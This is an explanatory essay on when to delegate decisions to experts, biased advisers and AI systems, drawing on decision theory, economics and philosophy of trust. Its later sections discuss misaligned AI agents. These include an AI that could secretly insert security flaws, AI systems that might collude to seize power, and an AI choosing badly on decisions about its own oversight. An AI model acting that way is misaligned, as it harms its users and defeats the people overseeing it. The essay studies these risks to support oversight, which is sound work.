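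Total trust can also depend on small details of what the expert might think. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert facing three possibilities, to which she would assign probabilities of 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16 if the second were true. A trustor who thinks the three equally likely can totally trust this expert. If those probabilities are changed to 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16, and nothing else is, nobody can totally trust her. She would then accept a gamble that pays 5, −1 or −10 in the three cases only if the second were true, in which case it loses 1.

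### Trust and accuracy

A natural explanation for trusting Alice with bets on rain is that her probabilities are more accurate. To test this, we need a measure of accuracy.

A scoring rule penalises a probability according to its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) explains why the penalty should not be the distance itself. Suppose one ball is drawn at random from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. A sensible person gives each colour a probability of 1/3, and her total penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. A person who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total penalty of only 1, whichever ball is drawn.

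Squaring the distances avoids this. The sensible person's penalty falls to 2/3, while the other person's is still 1. This squared penalty, called the Brier score, is strictly proper, which means that each person expects her own probability to do better than any other particular number. There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and which of two people counts as more accurate often depends on the rule used.

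The trustor has local trust in the expert on a yes-or-no question exactly when she expects the expert to be at least as accurate as herself under every strictly proper scoring rule that is continuous and always reduces the penalty for moving closer to the truth. Levinstein proved this for probabilities in 2019, and Dorst and colleagues extended it to estimates of any quantity in 2021. The trustor therefore has total trust exactly when she expects the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as her own under every such rule.

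A claim about betting can be equivalent to a claim about accuracy because every proper scoring rule is a weighted average over simple bets, as Mark Schervish proved in 1989. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6. She will accept a bet on rain if its break-even probability, t, is below 0.6 and refuse it otherwise. If it rains, her mistakes are the bets she refused, each of which would have paid 1 − t. If it stays dry, her mistakes are the bets she accepted, each of which costs her t. Her penalty is the weighted total of these missed gains or losses.

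Levinstein writes this with a function m(t), which gives the weight of bets with break-even probability t. Someone who gives rain a probability of x gets these penalties:

- if it rains, ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, with t running from x to 1
- if it stays dry, ∫ t m(t) dt, with t running from 0 to x

Giving every bet the same weight, m(t) = 2, produces the Brier score, whose penalty is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.6 therefore gets a penalty of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't. Setting m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) puts far more weight on bets with break-even probabilities near 0 and 1, and produces the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −ln x if it rains. The spherical score, another common rule, puts the most weight on bets with break-even probabilities near 0.5.

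The theorem about trust now follows fairly easily for yes-or-no questions. If delegating is at least as good as deciding alone on every simple bet, it is at least as good on every weighted average of them, and therefore on every proper rule. Conversely, if delegating does worse on some bet and there are finitely many possible forecasts, it also does worse on a small range of neighbouring bets. The expert then scores as less accurate than the trustor under a rule that puts nearly all its weight on that range.

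The trustor's expected Brier penalty is 0.240 and Alice's is 0.146, an improvement of 0.094. If someone picks the break-even probability of a bet at random between 0 and 1, delegating to Alice gains an average of 0.047 over deciding alone. This is exactly half the improvement in the Brier score, because the score gives each bet a weight of 2.

An expert can do well on average and still make bad bets, so the theorem needs the word "every". In another example from Dorst and colleagues, the trustor starts out 40% confident in a proposition. Half the time the expert says 90%, and the proposition is then true 80% of the time. The other half she says 40%, and it is always false. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.165, lower than the trustor's 0.24. But whenever she said 90%, she would accept a bet with a break-even probability of 0.85, and those bets lose money on average.

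Some philosophers think the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting someone to be more accurate is not enough to justify leaving every decision to her. Dorst and colleagues, however, find it intuitive that we prefer an expert's decisions because we expect her to be more accurate. This explanation works only if many measures of accuracy are reasonable, so they take the intuition as a reason to accept many. This argument is weaker than the theorem itself, since someone who favours the Brier score could reject the intuition.

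Levinstein's more practical way to choose between the rules is to weight bets by how likely they are to come up and how much is at stake in them. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of fire matters a lot to someone deciding whether to insure a house. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a 1% and a 0.01% chance of rain are equally negligible, and it matters only whether the chance is above or below about 50%. The accuracy a trustor needs therefore depends on which decisions she plans to delegate, and if she will face only umbrella decisions, she can reasonably delegate to someone who is very bad at estimating very small probabilities.

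Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a more direct proof for total trust. He scores a whole set of opinions at once by adding up the amounts at stake in all the gambles that someone with those opinions would wrongly accept or refuse. This measure links accuracy to good decisions by definition.

### What the theorems assume

Dorst and colleagues prove that the threshold condition and the preference for delegating are equivalent for total trust. For local trust, they prove only that the preference implies the condition, and they conjecture the converse. The converse does hold for yes-or-no questions, because every decision breaks down into simple bets, as the choice of rain insurance did. Questions with more than two answers are harder, because their decisions don't reduce to a single series of bets.

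The results also assume a finite number of possible worlds. According to Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, the equivalence between total trust and the preference for delegating does not hold in general when there are infinitely many. He illustrates how strange infinite cases can be with an example about a related theorem on the value of gathering evidence. Someone draws a number at random between 0 and 1. An agent may name any threshold. She wins that amount if the number is above the threshold and loses 1 otherwise. Before choosing, she learns that the number is at least x, where x is, unknown to her, the number itself. The chance that it is exactly x is zero, so she names x, sure that she will win x. But the number is always exactly x, so she loses 1 every time. Without this information, she would have named 0 and broken even.

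This matters more for the theory than for everyday delegation. A forecaster who rounds her probabilities to the nearest percent can give only 101 different forecasts, and a trustor can usually divide the possible outcomes just as coarsely.

The assumption that the expert uses the trustor's payoffs is much harder to meet in practice. It holds for a companion who wants exactly what the walker wants. But an assistant bribed by a supplier may know better than his employer which supplier is best. She could completely trust his probabilities and still be right not to let him choose.

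## When should a decision go to an agent whose aims differ from one's own?

An investor who follows her financial adviser's recommendations often knows that he earns a commission on whatever she invests. She may still do better by following his advice than by guessing, because he knows much more than she does.

Economists usually study this trade-off with a simple example, which *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies to financial advisers. An investor ought to invest a share x of her savings. She thinks every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, but her adviser knows x. If she invests a share a, her loss is (a − x)². The adviser would prefer her to invest x + b, where b is his bias.

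If the investor decides alone, she should choose 1/2, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the adviser decide, he chooses x + b, and her loss is always b². Delegating is therefore better when b² < 1/12, or when b is below 1/(2√3), about 0.29. For example, if the adviser always invests 20 percentage points too much, her loss is 0.04, and she should delegate. If he invests 30 points too much, her loss rises to 0.09, and she should choose 1/2 herself.

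The cutoff depends on how much she already knows. Suppose she has worked out that the right share is between 0.4 and 0.6. Choosing 0.5 then gives her an average loss of only 0.0033, so delegating is worthwhile only if the adviser's bias, b, is below about 0.06. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 was worth delegating to when she knew nothing, but now she should decide for herself, even though his bias hasn't changed.

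### Why not just ask for advice?

A trustor who could hear Alice's forecast before betting on rain did at least as well as one who left the bet to Alice. But Alice reported what she believed, and the adviser has a reason not to. If he expected the investor to believe him, he would report x + b instead of x. The investor would know this and subtract b, so he would add more than b, and she could learn nothing from precise reports.

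Rough reports can still be credible. If b is 0.1, the most the adviser can credibly tell her is whether x is above or below 0.3. She then invests 0.65 or 0.15, the midpoint of the range he has indicated. When x is 0.3, he would like her to invest 0.4, which is equally far from both. He therefore prefers 0.65 when x is higher and 0.15 when it is lower, so he has no reason to lie. Her average loss is about 0.031, three times the 0.01 she would lose by letting him decide. Once b reaches 0.25, he can't credibly tell her anything, but delegating is still better than guessing until b reaches 0.29.

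Ottaviani shows that delegating beats asking for advice in this model whenever the advice is informative at all. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proves more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to communicate with him, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An agent who expects a veto has a reason to shade his proposals, just as the adviser does with his advice.

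The investor does better if she sets a limit in advance, letting the adviser choose any share up to 1 − b. This reduces her average loss to b² − (4/3)b³. With a bias of 0.1, the loss falls only slightly, from 0.01 to 0.0087. With a bias of 0.3, it falls from 0.09 to 0.054, so she should delegate, but only with the limit. She has to know his bias to set the right limit.

These results assume that the bias is the same whatever the right answer is. In practice, a worker's interests may usually match his manager's but occasionally conflict with them. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that advice can then be better than delegation, and they tested such a case in a laboratory. A manager and a worker faced a choice of three projects, and only the worker knew the circumstances. In three of the four circumstances, the same project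 was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's best project was the worker's worst.

A manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance that her interests conflict with the worker's is below 30%. Between 30% and about 48%, she should rule out the project the worker prefers when their interests conflict, and above that she should allow only one project. The managers in the experiment imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But they often kept the decision and asked the workers for advice, and a higher chance of conflict did not make them consistently more or less likely to delegate. Keeping the decision hurt them less than it might have, because the workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the managers' and distorted it mainly when their interests conflicted.

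### Alignment, accuracy and reach

The adviser knows the right answer, and the investor knows his bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop both assumptions. They write about people delegating to AI systems, but their mathematics applies equally to delegating to a person. In their framework, the decision to delegate depends on three features of the agent:

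- accuracy, or how good its beliefs are
- value alignment, or how closely its aims match the trustor's
- reach, or which acts are available to it and which decisions it will face

The trustor has probabilities π over a finite set of states and a utility function u, which scores the possible results by her preferences. In state ω, the agent has its own probabilities P_ω and utility function V_ω, so it may score the same act quite differently. Given a set of acts A, the agent picks the act B_ω(A) with the highest expected utility according to P_ω and V_ω. Because the trustor doesn't know which state is actual, she is also unsure what the agent believes and wants.

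She is willing to delegate universally, or in their terms "values" the agent, if for every decision problem A and every act a in it

E_π[u(B(A))] ≥ E_π[u(a)].

If the agent shares her utility function, this is the preference for delegating that Dorst and colleagues proved equivalent to total trust. Herrmann and colleagues' main new theorem covers agents with different aims. Let [ω] be the set of states in which the agent has the same beliefs and aims as in ω. Under some further assumptions, the trustor values the agent if and only if, for every state ω and any two acts a and b,

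if E_π[u(a) | [ω]] > E_π[u(b) | [ω]], then E_ω[V_ω(a)] > E_ω[V_ω(b)].

If she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent would have to share any preference she then had for one act over another. Their beliefs must also match closely. If the agent thinks rain is more likely than snow, she must consider rain at least as likely as snow once she knows this. The agent may have its own preferences only where she would be indifferent, such as between two suppliers she considers equally good.

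### Why trusting an agent with every decision requires so much

The theorem is so strict because "every decision" includes decisions designed to expose a particular fault. Consider again the manager whose assistant may have taken a bribe, with some invented figures. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier has bribed him. If he is honest, he will choose a better supplier than she would and save her $1,000. If he has taken the bribe, he will choose the supplier who paid him, and this will cost her $5,000 more than choosing for herself. On average, delegating gains her

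0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $400.

She should let him choose, because his knowledge when he is honest is worth more to her than the risk that he is not.

Now suppose that she faces a different decision, in which nothing is at stake unless he has taken the bribe. She can arrange either of the following:

- if he has taken a bribe, the contract goes to the supplier she would have chosen, and otherwise nothing changes
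- if he has taken a bribe, the contract goes to the supplier who paid him, and otherwise nothing changes

If he is honest, it doesn't matter which he picks. If he is corrupt, he picks the second, which costs her $5,000. Delegating this decision loses her $500 on average, since she gains nothing from it in the 90% of cases where he is honest. So she can't be willing to leave every decision to him.

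Herrmann and colleagues' proof works the same way for any disagreement. Suppose that, with some combination of beliefs and aims it might have, the agent would choose b when the trustor, knowing the agent had that combination, would prefer a. The proof constructs two new acts that lead to a and b respectively if the agent has that combination, and to the same fixed result if it doesn't. An agent with that combination knows its own beliefs and aims, so it treats the choice as one between a and b and picks the act that leads to b. The trustor would do better to choose the other act herself. Her average loss from deferring is the difference in value to her between a and b, multiplied by the chance that the agent has that combination.

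This argument requires richness, the assumption that for any two acts and any event, there is a third act that gives the result of the first act if the event happens and of the second if it doesn't. Without it, the trustor might never face the decision that exposes the agent. The proof also requires that an agent who is indifferent between two acts might choose either.

Some ordinary decisions, such as whether to audit the assistant's purchases, matter mostly if he has been cheating. So the manager shouldn't leave the audit decision to him, even if she is right to let him make the purchases.

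The theorem applies equally to small and large differences in aims. If an adviser with a bias of 0.01 chose how much the investor should invest, her loss would be only 0.0001. But if she let him choose between investing the right amount and investing one percentage point too much, he would always choose the second. He therefore fails the test for universal delegation, as would an adviser with any positive bias. An adviser can fail the test and still be an excellent choice for every decision his client will face.

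Herrmann and colleagues think the theorem helps explain why full automation might be unwise even with very capable AI systems. This seems right to the extent that a widely used system will face a wide range of decisions, including some about its own oversight. If the range is limited, the trustor can accept more disagreement. For example, the trustor could still trust the overcautious forecaster with any simple bet on rain.

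### Scoring an agent on the decisions it will face

A trustor often has to choose whether to delegate before she knows which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues suggest scoring the agent on the likely decisions, using a method adapted from the philosopher Jason Konek. They consider only gambles that the agent can accept or refuse, and refusing always yields nothing. The trustor's beliefs about which gambles will come up form a probability distribution, μ.

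As with Levinstein's penalties for bets on rain, the agent's mistakes are the losing gambles it accepts and the winning ones it refuses. The expected loss, L, is the average amount at stake in them. If the trustor and the agent would face the same gambles, she should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no greater than hers. An agent with different aims can meet this condition if its knowledge prevents more loss than its aims cause.

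But the agent may face different gambles from the trustor because it can do things she can't. An AI system might conduct negotiations that its user could not, or have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. The trustor then needs to count successes as well as mistakes. Let G be the average payoff from winning gambles that the agent accepts. The agent's net score is S = L − G, where lower is better. The trustor should delegate if the agent's score on the gambles it would face is no higher than her own score on the gambles she would face.

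In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Bob can reach more boxes. Each comes across a random box within reach and can open it or leave it closed. They open a box if its average payoff is at least zero.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average payoff | Open it? | Expected loss (L) | Expected gain (G) | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | 2 | 4 | both |
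| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | 4 | 4 | both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | 1.67 | 0 | both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | 0 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | 0 | 5 | Bob |

The first box has a one-third chance of losing 6, for an expected loss of 2, and a one-third chance each of winning 3 and 9, for an expected gain of 4. The third box stays closed, so its loss comes from the winnings of 2 and 3 that they miss.

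Alice's expected loss over her three boxes is 2.56 and her expected gain is 2.67, so her score, loss minus gain, is −0.11. Bob's expected loss over all five boxes is 1.53 and his expected gain is 3.10, so his score is −1.57. Bob is no wiser than Alice, but she should delegate to him because his score is lower.

Alice also does better on average by delegating, since she makes 0.67 on her own and 1.90 if Bob acts for her. She would still gain if he charged her a fee of 1, even though the fee would give him an interest that conflicts with hers. In principle, reach can make up for any difference in aims. If the worst of Bob's options is better for Alice than the best of her own, she should delegate to him even if he is trying to harm her. But greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate. If Bob might come across much worse gambles than Alice would, she might do better on her own, even if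 she would leave any particular decision to him.

However, comparing scores can lead to a different decision from comparing average payoffs, because the net score treats a missed win as a loss, although missing it leaves the trustor no poorer. Suppose Alice can only reach a box that is certain to pay 1. Half the time Bob finds a box certain to pay 3 and opens it, and half the time he finds one certain to pay 4 and, for reasons of his own, leaves it closed. He makes her 1.5 on average, so she should delegate. But his score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and hers is −1, so by the scores she should not. When the trustor and the agent face different gambles, it seems better to compare average payoffs directly, as the framework's own standard of maximising expected utility requires.

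Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which they acknowledge is rarely true of real people or AI systems. They also suggest that a trustor could learn whether to delegate by trying it repeatedly, but this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because a single failure may do too much harm.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If a trustor can't find out an agent's aims, she may still be able to limit the harm it does. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies an AI system that will either help or harm its designer as much as possible. In the paper's medical example, treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't. It works for 4/9 of patients under 40, so a hospital that can't tell these patients apart should treat none of them.

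Suppose the hospital fixes the share of patients to treat at 4/9, gives the AI full information and lets it choose the patients. A helpful AI picks exactly those who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A harmful one picks only patients who don't benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. If the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8, this plan scores −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody.

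Now suppose the hospital treats only one patient in six. It also restricts the AI's information so that any group of patients the AI can pick out has at least a one-third chance of benefiting. A helpful AI still treats only patients who benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. But one-third of the patients a harmful AI chooses will also benefit, so the worst payoff is −1/18. The plan scores 1/36, which is better than treating nobody.

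Fudenberg and Liang also show that a more cautious hospital should rely on the AI for fewer groups of patients. If treatment works for 70% of patients aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75, a hospital that becomes more cautious should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first, then the middle group, then the youngest, even though the AI's aims are equally uncertain in all three. The success rate for the youngest group is closest to one half, so the hospital's own information is least useful there and it gives up the least by relying on the AI.

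### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

The supplier's bribe harms the manager through the decision she delegated. But the assistant might also need the company's bank details to pay suppliers, and could then empty the account. Daniel Kokotajlo separates these two risks in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). "Decision-handoff" means letting AI systems make decisions, in practice if not officially. "Trust-handoff" means putting them in a position where they could do serious harm if they chose to, and trusting them not to.

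He illustrates handing over trust and handing over decisions with a programmer who uses an AI system to write code. If the system could insert security flaws without the programmer noticing, the programmer has handed over trust. If the programmer also stops choosing how to organise the code and accepts nearly every suggestion at a glance, he has handed over decisions too. A formal right to object makes little difference. Similarly, anyone who wants to predict whether a kingdom with a child king will go to war should study the king's vizier, even if the child has the last word on every law.

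Kokotajlo compares the choice to a charity's board appointing a chief executive. A candidate might never lie to the board and always resign if told to, but still take risks that the board would not. The board could safely give her a powerful position but would regret letting her set the charity's direction. The reverse is also possible in principle. AI systems could make all the important decisions under controls that would stop them from seizing power if they tried. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine on a large scale, so he expects trust-handoff to come first.

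He expects powerful people to hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. He is not confident about this, and the charity example suggests that a long gap between the two handoffs could be sensible. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raises the possibility that decision-handoff will be temporary, with AI systems returning decisions to people, and recommends keeping human institutions in place for that reason.

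One commenter objected that both ideas are poorly defined. Suppose many different AI systems monitor each other and could take over only if they all colluded. Kokotajlo describes this as an extreme form of trust-handoff, but he also mentions AI systems watching each other as a possible way to avoid trust-handoff. A company's employees could likewise destroy it if they all decided to, but it would be odd to call that trust-handoff by its shareholders. Without a clear definition, nobody can show that a prediction of trust-handoff was wrong, and people who argue about whether to allow it may not actually disagree. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are, and whether power lies with one AI system or several competing ones.

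Kokotajlo replied that he liked the comparison with human society and was somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. He denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable but agreed that they should be easier to measure. When another commenter found most of the distinction useless, Kokotajlo answered that it would help in political debate. For example, supporters of a risky plan might say that people will still make all the important decisions, and a critic could reply that the plan hands over trust anyway.

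The objection is strongest against treating trust-handoff as a single event with a date. Kokotajlo says that both kinds of handoff come in degrees, and the question can often be answered for a particular agent. For example, the manager can find out whether her assistant could empty the account before anyone noticed. But "trust" is a confusing name for this, because here the word describes how exposed she is, not what she thinks of him. Baier's customers are exposed to the poisoner without trusting him, and Kokotajlo allows that people might hand over trust because their other options are worse.

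A third commenter suggested that a president who makes all his own decisions, but bases them on an AI system's briefings, might in effect be handing them off. Ottaviani treats financial advice the same way: an investor who always does exactly what her adviser recommends has delegated the decision to him. She may even be worse off than if she had delegated it openly. Suppose half of the adviser's clients follow his recommendations exactly and half correct for his bias, but he can't tell which are which. He will then recommend x + 2b to everyone. The clients who correct for his bias invest the right amount, while the others lose 4b², four times what they would lose if he knew that all his clients did as he said.

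## Why can't every decision be assessed on its own?

The manager could work out which decisions to leave to her assistant because there were only three kinds and she already knew how often he succeeded at each. People who delegate usually face the tractability problem. They have too many decisions and too little evidence about each, and they often can't tell which past decisions a new one resembles. Checking the trustee's work can also take as much effort as doing it.

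### The number of decisions

Suppose the assistant makes 40 small choices a day, such as which email to answer first, and works 250 days a year. That is 10,000 choices. If the manager spent two minutes deciding whether to leave each one to him, it would take her more than 330 hours a year, or about eight working weeks. Many of the decisions aren't worth that much effort. Letting him schedule a meeting gains her $20 if he does it well. If her time is worth $60 an hour, twenty minutes of thought would use up that gain.

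The manager would also have to know about the decisions in advance. In Baier's example, neither the child nor his parent expected the mailbox to be sealed. Even a short instruction like "renew the cleaning contract" leaves the assistant to choose when to call, what to concede, which clauses to question and when to walk away, and some of these choices depend on what the other side says. To list and assess them all, the manager would have to do much of the negotiating herself.

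### How much evidence is enough?

Large contracts are the hardest case, because a failure costs $50,000 and a success gains only $2,000. They are worth delegating only to someone who fails less than once in 26 attempts (about 3.8%). Suppose the manager wants strong evidence that a new assistant meets this standard.

If his true failure rate is f and the contracts are independent of each other, the chance that he completes n of them without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. She can put a 95% upper bound on f by finding the failure rate at which a clean record of this length would have only a 5% chance:

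(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the bound down to 3.8%, she needs about 78 contracts without a failure. At ten contracts a year, that takes nearly eight years.

Even a good assistant would probably fail this test. If he fails 2% of the time, the manager gains $960 on average by leaving contracts to him, but he has only about a 21% chance of completing 78 in a row without a failure. If he fails once, she needs a record of about 123 contracts to reach the same bound.

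The 95% standard is stricter than it needs to be if she only wants to come out ahead on average. For that, she just has to put the chance that the next contract will fail below 1 in 26. If she starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, that chance is 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures, so 25 clean contracts are enough. But on the same assumption, his first contract has an even chance of failing, and leaving it to him would lose her $24,000 on average, so she would have to supervise him closely for two and a half years.

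A manager who starts with a better opinion of an employee could delegate a decision to him sooner. She might have formed that opinion from his references or his work on purchases, in which case she is already using evidence about other decisions.

So far we have treated all contracts as alike. Suppose ten yes-or-no features might affect how well he does, such as whether the supplier is new, whether the deal runs for more than a year and whether the price is in a foreign currency. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of contract. Testing him separately on each kind would take about 80,000 contracts, or 8,000 years, and even 25 contracts of each kind would take more than 2,500 years. Most of the ten features probably matter very little, but to ignore whether a supplier is new, for example, the manager has to assume that she can learn something about how he will do with old suppliers from his record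 with new ones.

### Which past decisions count?

Suppose an assistant has negotiated 40 contracts, and the next is a minor one for software from a familiar supplier, with a break-even probability of 0.67. These figures are again invented.

| Past contracts | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| With familiar suppliers | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| For software | 10 | 4 | 40% |
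| For software, with familiar suppliers | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The new contract belongs in every row. If the manager goes by his record on all contracts, she should leave it to him, but only just. If she goes by his record with familiar suppliers, she should leave it to him confidently, and if she goes by his record on software, she should do it herself. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, which can have different success rates, and the evidence doesn't determine which class to use.

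The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The last row is the narrowest, but it contains only two contracts. If the manager describes the new contract in full, including the date and the other negotiator's name, it has no precedents. Even if she follows Reichenbach's advice, she still has to decide how many cases make a statistic reliable and whether the familiar supplier or the software matters more.

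She can make progress by thinking about causes. If the assistant did badly on software because he didn't understand licensing terms, and he has since taken a course on them, the 40% is out of date. If familiar suppliers give him good terms because they want to keep the firm's business, a familiar software supplier probably will too. But then she is relying on a theory of what he is good at and why, which she can't get just by counting his successes on one kind of contract.

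### Can she check his work instead?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people would not need to trust others if they had a guarantee that those others would do what they were relied on to do. A manager who could inspect every decision before it took effect would almost have that guarantee.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what it costs. The assistant gets 5% of purchases wrong, and each mistake costs $200, so a perfect check saves an average of $10 per purchase. If the check costs more than that, the manager should leave the purchases unchecked. For the large contracts, which he gets wrong 30% of the time, checking could make delegation worthwhile. Suppose the $2,000 gain is entirely the value of her own time, and she negotiates a contract herself whenever she finds his version unacceptable. Delegating then saves her time on average if checking a contract takes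 less than 70% of the time she would need to negotiate it.

Some decisions are much easier to check than to make. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a completed sudoku is right, even if it took an hour to solve. A contract is harder to check. The manager can read the clauses her assistant agreed to, but to find out whether he could have got a lower price, she would have to learn about the supplier's position, as he did. Dessein's result about vetoes adds another problem, since an agent who expects her to overrule him has a reason to distort his proposals.

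A reviewer could save time by checking one contract in five, but she learns about the other four only if they resemble the one she checked. She still has to work out which contracts are alike.

### Trust as a way to stop assessing

Several writers argue that people trust partly to avoid the work of assessing each decision separately. If they are right, someone who did this work anyway would lose one of the main benefits of trust, even if she had time for it.

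The best-known version comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in *Trust and Power*, whose part on trust first appeared in 1968. Luhmann thinks that a person without any trust could not get up in the morning. Such a person could not take precautions either, because guarding against one danger means trusting that other things will stay as they are. The world contains far more possibilities than anyone can prepare for, and trust reduces this complexity by allowing people to do what Luhmann calls "prune the future". His account of trust belongs to a general theory of social systems, but Kroeger (2019), in *Unlocking the treasure trove*, argues that researchers can use the account without accepting the theory.

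Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, compare trust with prediction. Both let people plan as if many possible events had no chance of happening. But prediction requires collecting and processing information, and people lack the time to do this for everything that might affect them. Trust is quicker. On their account, it starts from evidence but goes beyond it, and a person trusts once she no longer wants more evidence. Lewis and Weigert acknowledge that distrust simplifies life too, because people who distrust also know what to do, which is to be suspicious and monitor. For example, a manager who keeps every contract for herself follows as simple a rule as one who delegates them all.

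Luhmann's argument also covers two attitudes that he later separated, confidence and trust. In his *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), people who leave home each morning without considering whether to carry a weapon have confidence. Someone who hires a babysitter, knowing that he might turn out badly and that she could stay at home instead, has trust. The argument about getting out of bed is mainly about confidence. It shows that the manager can't question everything at once, but she could still question her assistant, since relying on him is one of the few things she has a choice about. Luhmann doubted the value of deriving rules of conduct from the fact that people can't live without trust.

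In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines one of several forms of trust as an attitude of not questioning that someone will do something. This attitude combines a disposition to accept straight away that they will do it with a second disposition to resist questions about the first. People can trust objects in this way too. A novice climber who keeps reminding herself that the rope is strong relies on it without yet trusting it, while an experienced climber trusts the rope and thinks only about the climb.

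Nguyen lost this kind of trust in other drivers after one of them swerved across a narrow road and hit his car. He would have given the same estimate of the average driver's goodwill before and after the crash, and he depended on other drivers just as much. But after the crash he couldn't stop wondering about them. If trust were only a probability, as Bauer defines it, his trust would not have changed.

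On Nguyen's account, a manager who decides afresh each time whether to leave a purchase to her assistant does not trust him with purchases, however often she decides to. But she can trust him and still assess him in general. Nguyen gives the example of a researcher who studies how unreliable memory is and worries about her own. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question her particular memories of what she had for breakfast or when her next appointment is. Trust is also compatible with occasional doubts. Someone who trusts a friend on film trivia can suspect that the friend got one cast list wrong and still accept the rest. The manager could therefore review the assistant's purchases once a year, question the occasional strange one, and otherwise leave them to him.

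This arrangement leaves her exposed between reviews. Nguyen points out that people who accept a conclusion on trust don't receive the reasoning behind it, so they may not notice when that reasoning is bad. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* finds the same conflict in software that advises doctors and other professionals. It argues that users can benefit from the software's explanations only if they scrutinise them, whereas trusting the software means putting questions about it out of mind. One remedy the paper suggests is to have some people trust the software and others scrutinise it. In the manager's firm, an auditor could examine the purchases while she goes on accepting them.

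Frost-Arnold (2012), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, asks when it makes sense to trust without enough evidence. She imagines a patient facing a minor procedure who barely knows her doctor and has read that oversight of doctors in the area is lax. Investigating him would take a lot of time and make her anxious. The patient might instead choose to plan on the assumption that he will do the job properly, which Frost-Arnold calls coping trust. She only has to take this for granted in her practical reasoning, not believe it. That matters because most people can't choose their beliefs.

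Coping trust is most reasonable when betrayal would do little harm. Frost-Arnold weighs the effort of gathering evidence against its benefits, and those benefits depend on the stakes. If the manager takes it for granted that the assistant will buy well, she in effect rounds his 0.95 up to 1. This is harmless for ordinary purchases, since she should delegate them at either figure. For equipment on which a mistake costs $2,000, she should delegate at 1 but not at 0.95. To round up safely, she still has to remember which purchases are too risky to leave to him.

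Nguyen and Frost-Arnold give good reasons for trusting someone with more than one decision at a time, but not for trusting them with everything. Frost-Arnold confines her account to three-place trust. Nguyen says that trust almost always covers only particular functions, so a patient who trusts her doctor isn't trusting him to play jazz. The manager could stop assessing each of her assistant's purchases without trusting the assistant with anything else.

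### Asking what caused a claim

In *On Trust*, John Wentworth explains that when he hears a claim, he asks what process led the speaker to make it and whether that process tends to produce true claims. Once he has answered those questions, he finds little further use for the concept of trust. For example, suppose his friend Alice says that a certain drug prevents pancreatic cancer. If she read it in the news, he mostly ignores it, because reporters often misread weak studies. If she usually checks the methods and statistics of papers, he takes her claim as strong evidence.

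Wentworth's best guess is that people who talk about trust have something like a contract in mind. The speaker promises to say true things, the listener promises to believe her, and he will punish her somehow if she turns out to be wrong. Wentworth thinks such a contract rarely helps. Many people are wrong because they judge evidence badly, and the threat of punishment doesn't make them judge it better. It is also hard to prove that a statement is false, and the threat gives a speaker who discovers her own mistake a reason to hide it.

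Several readers replied that he had left out the effort it takes to check. One interpreted "trust me on this" as a request to skip an analysis that the listener could do but that would take a lot of work, with the speaker staking her reputation on the conclusion. Another said that trusting colleagues means not having to double-check their work, so everyone can work faster. A speaker may also have information she isn't free to share, in which case the listener can't fully examine how she reached her conclusion.

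Wentworth could answer that his question takes little effort, since he describes asking it automatically. But that is because he relies on what he has already learned about the speaker. "Alice is one of those friends who check the statistics" is a judgement about Alice, drawn from many earlier conversations, and he can apply it to her next claim about medicine without looking up the paper. He avoids the word "trust", but he has combined his judgements about many of her claims into a view of how she works.

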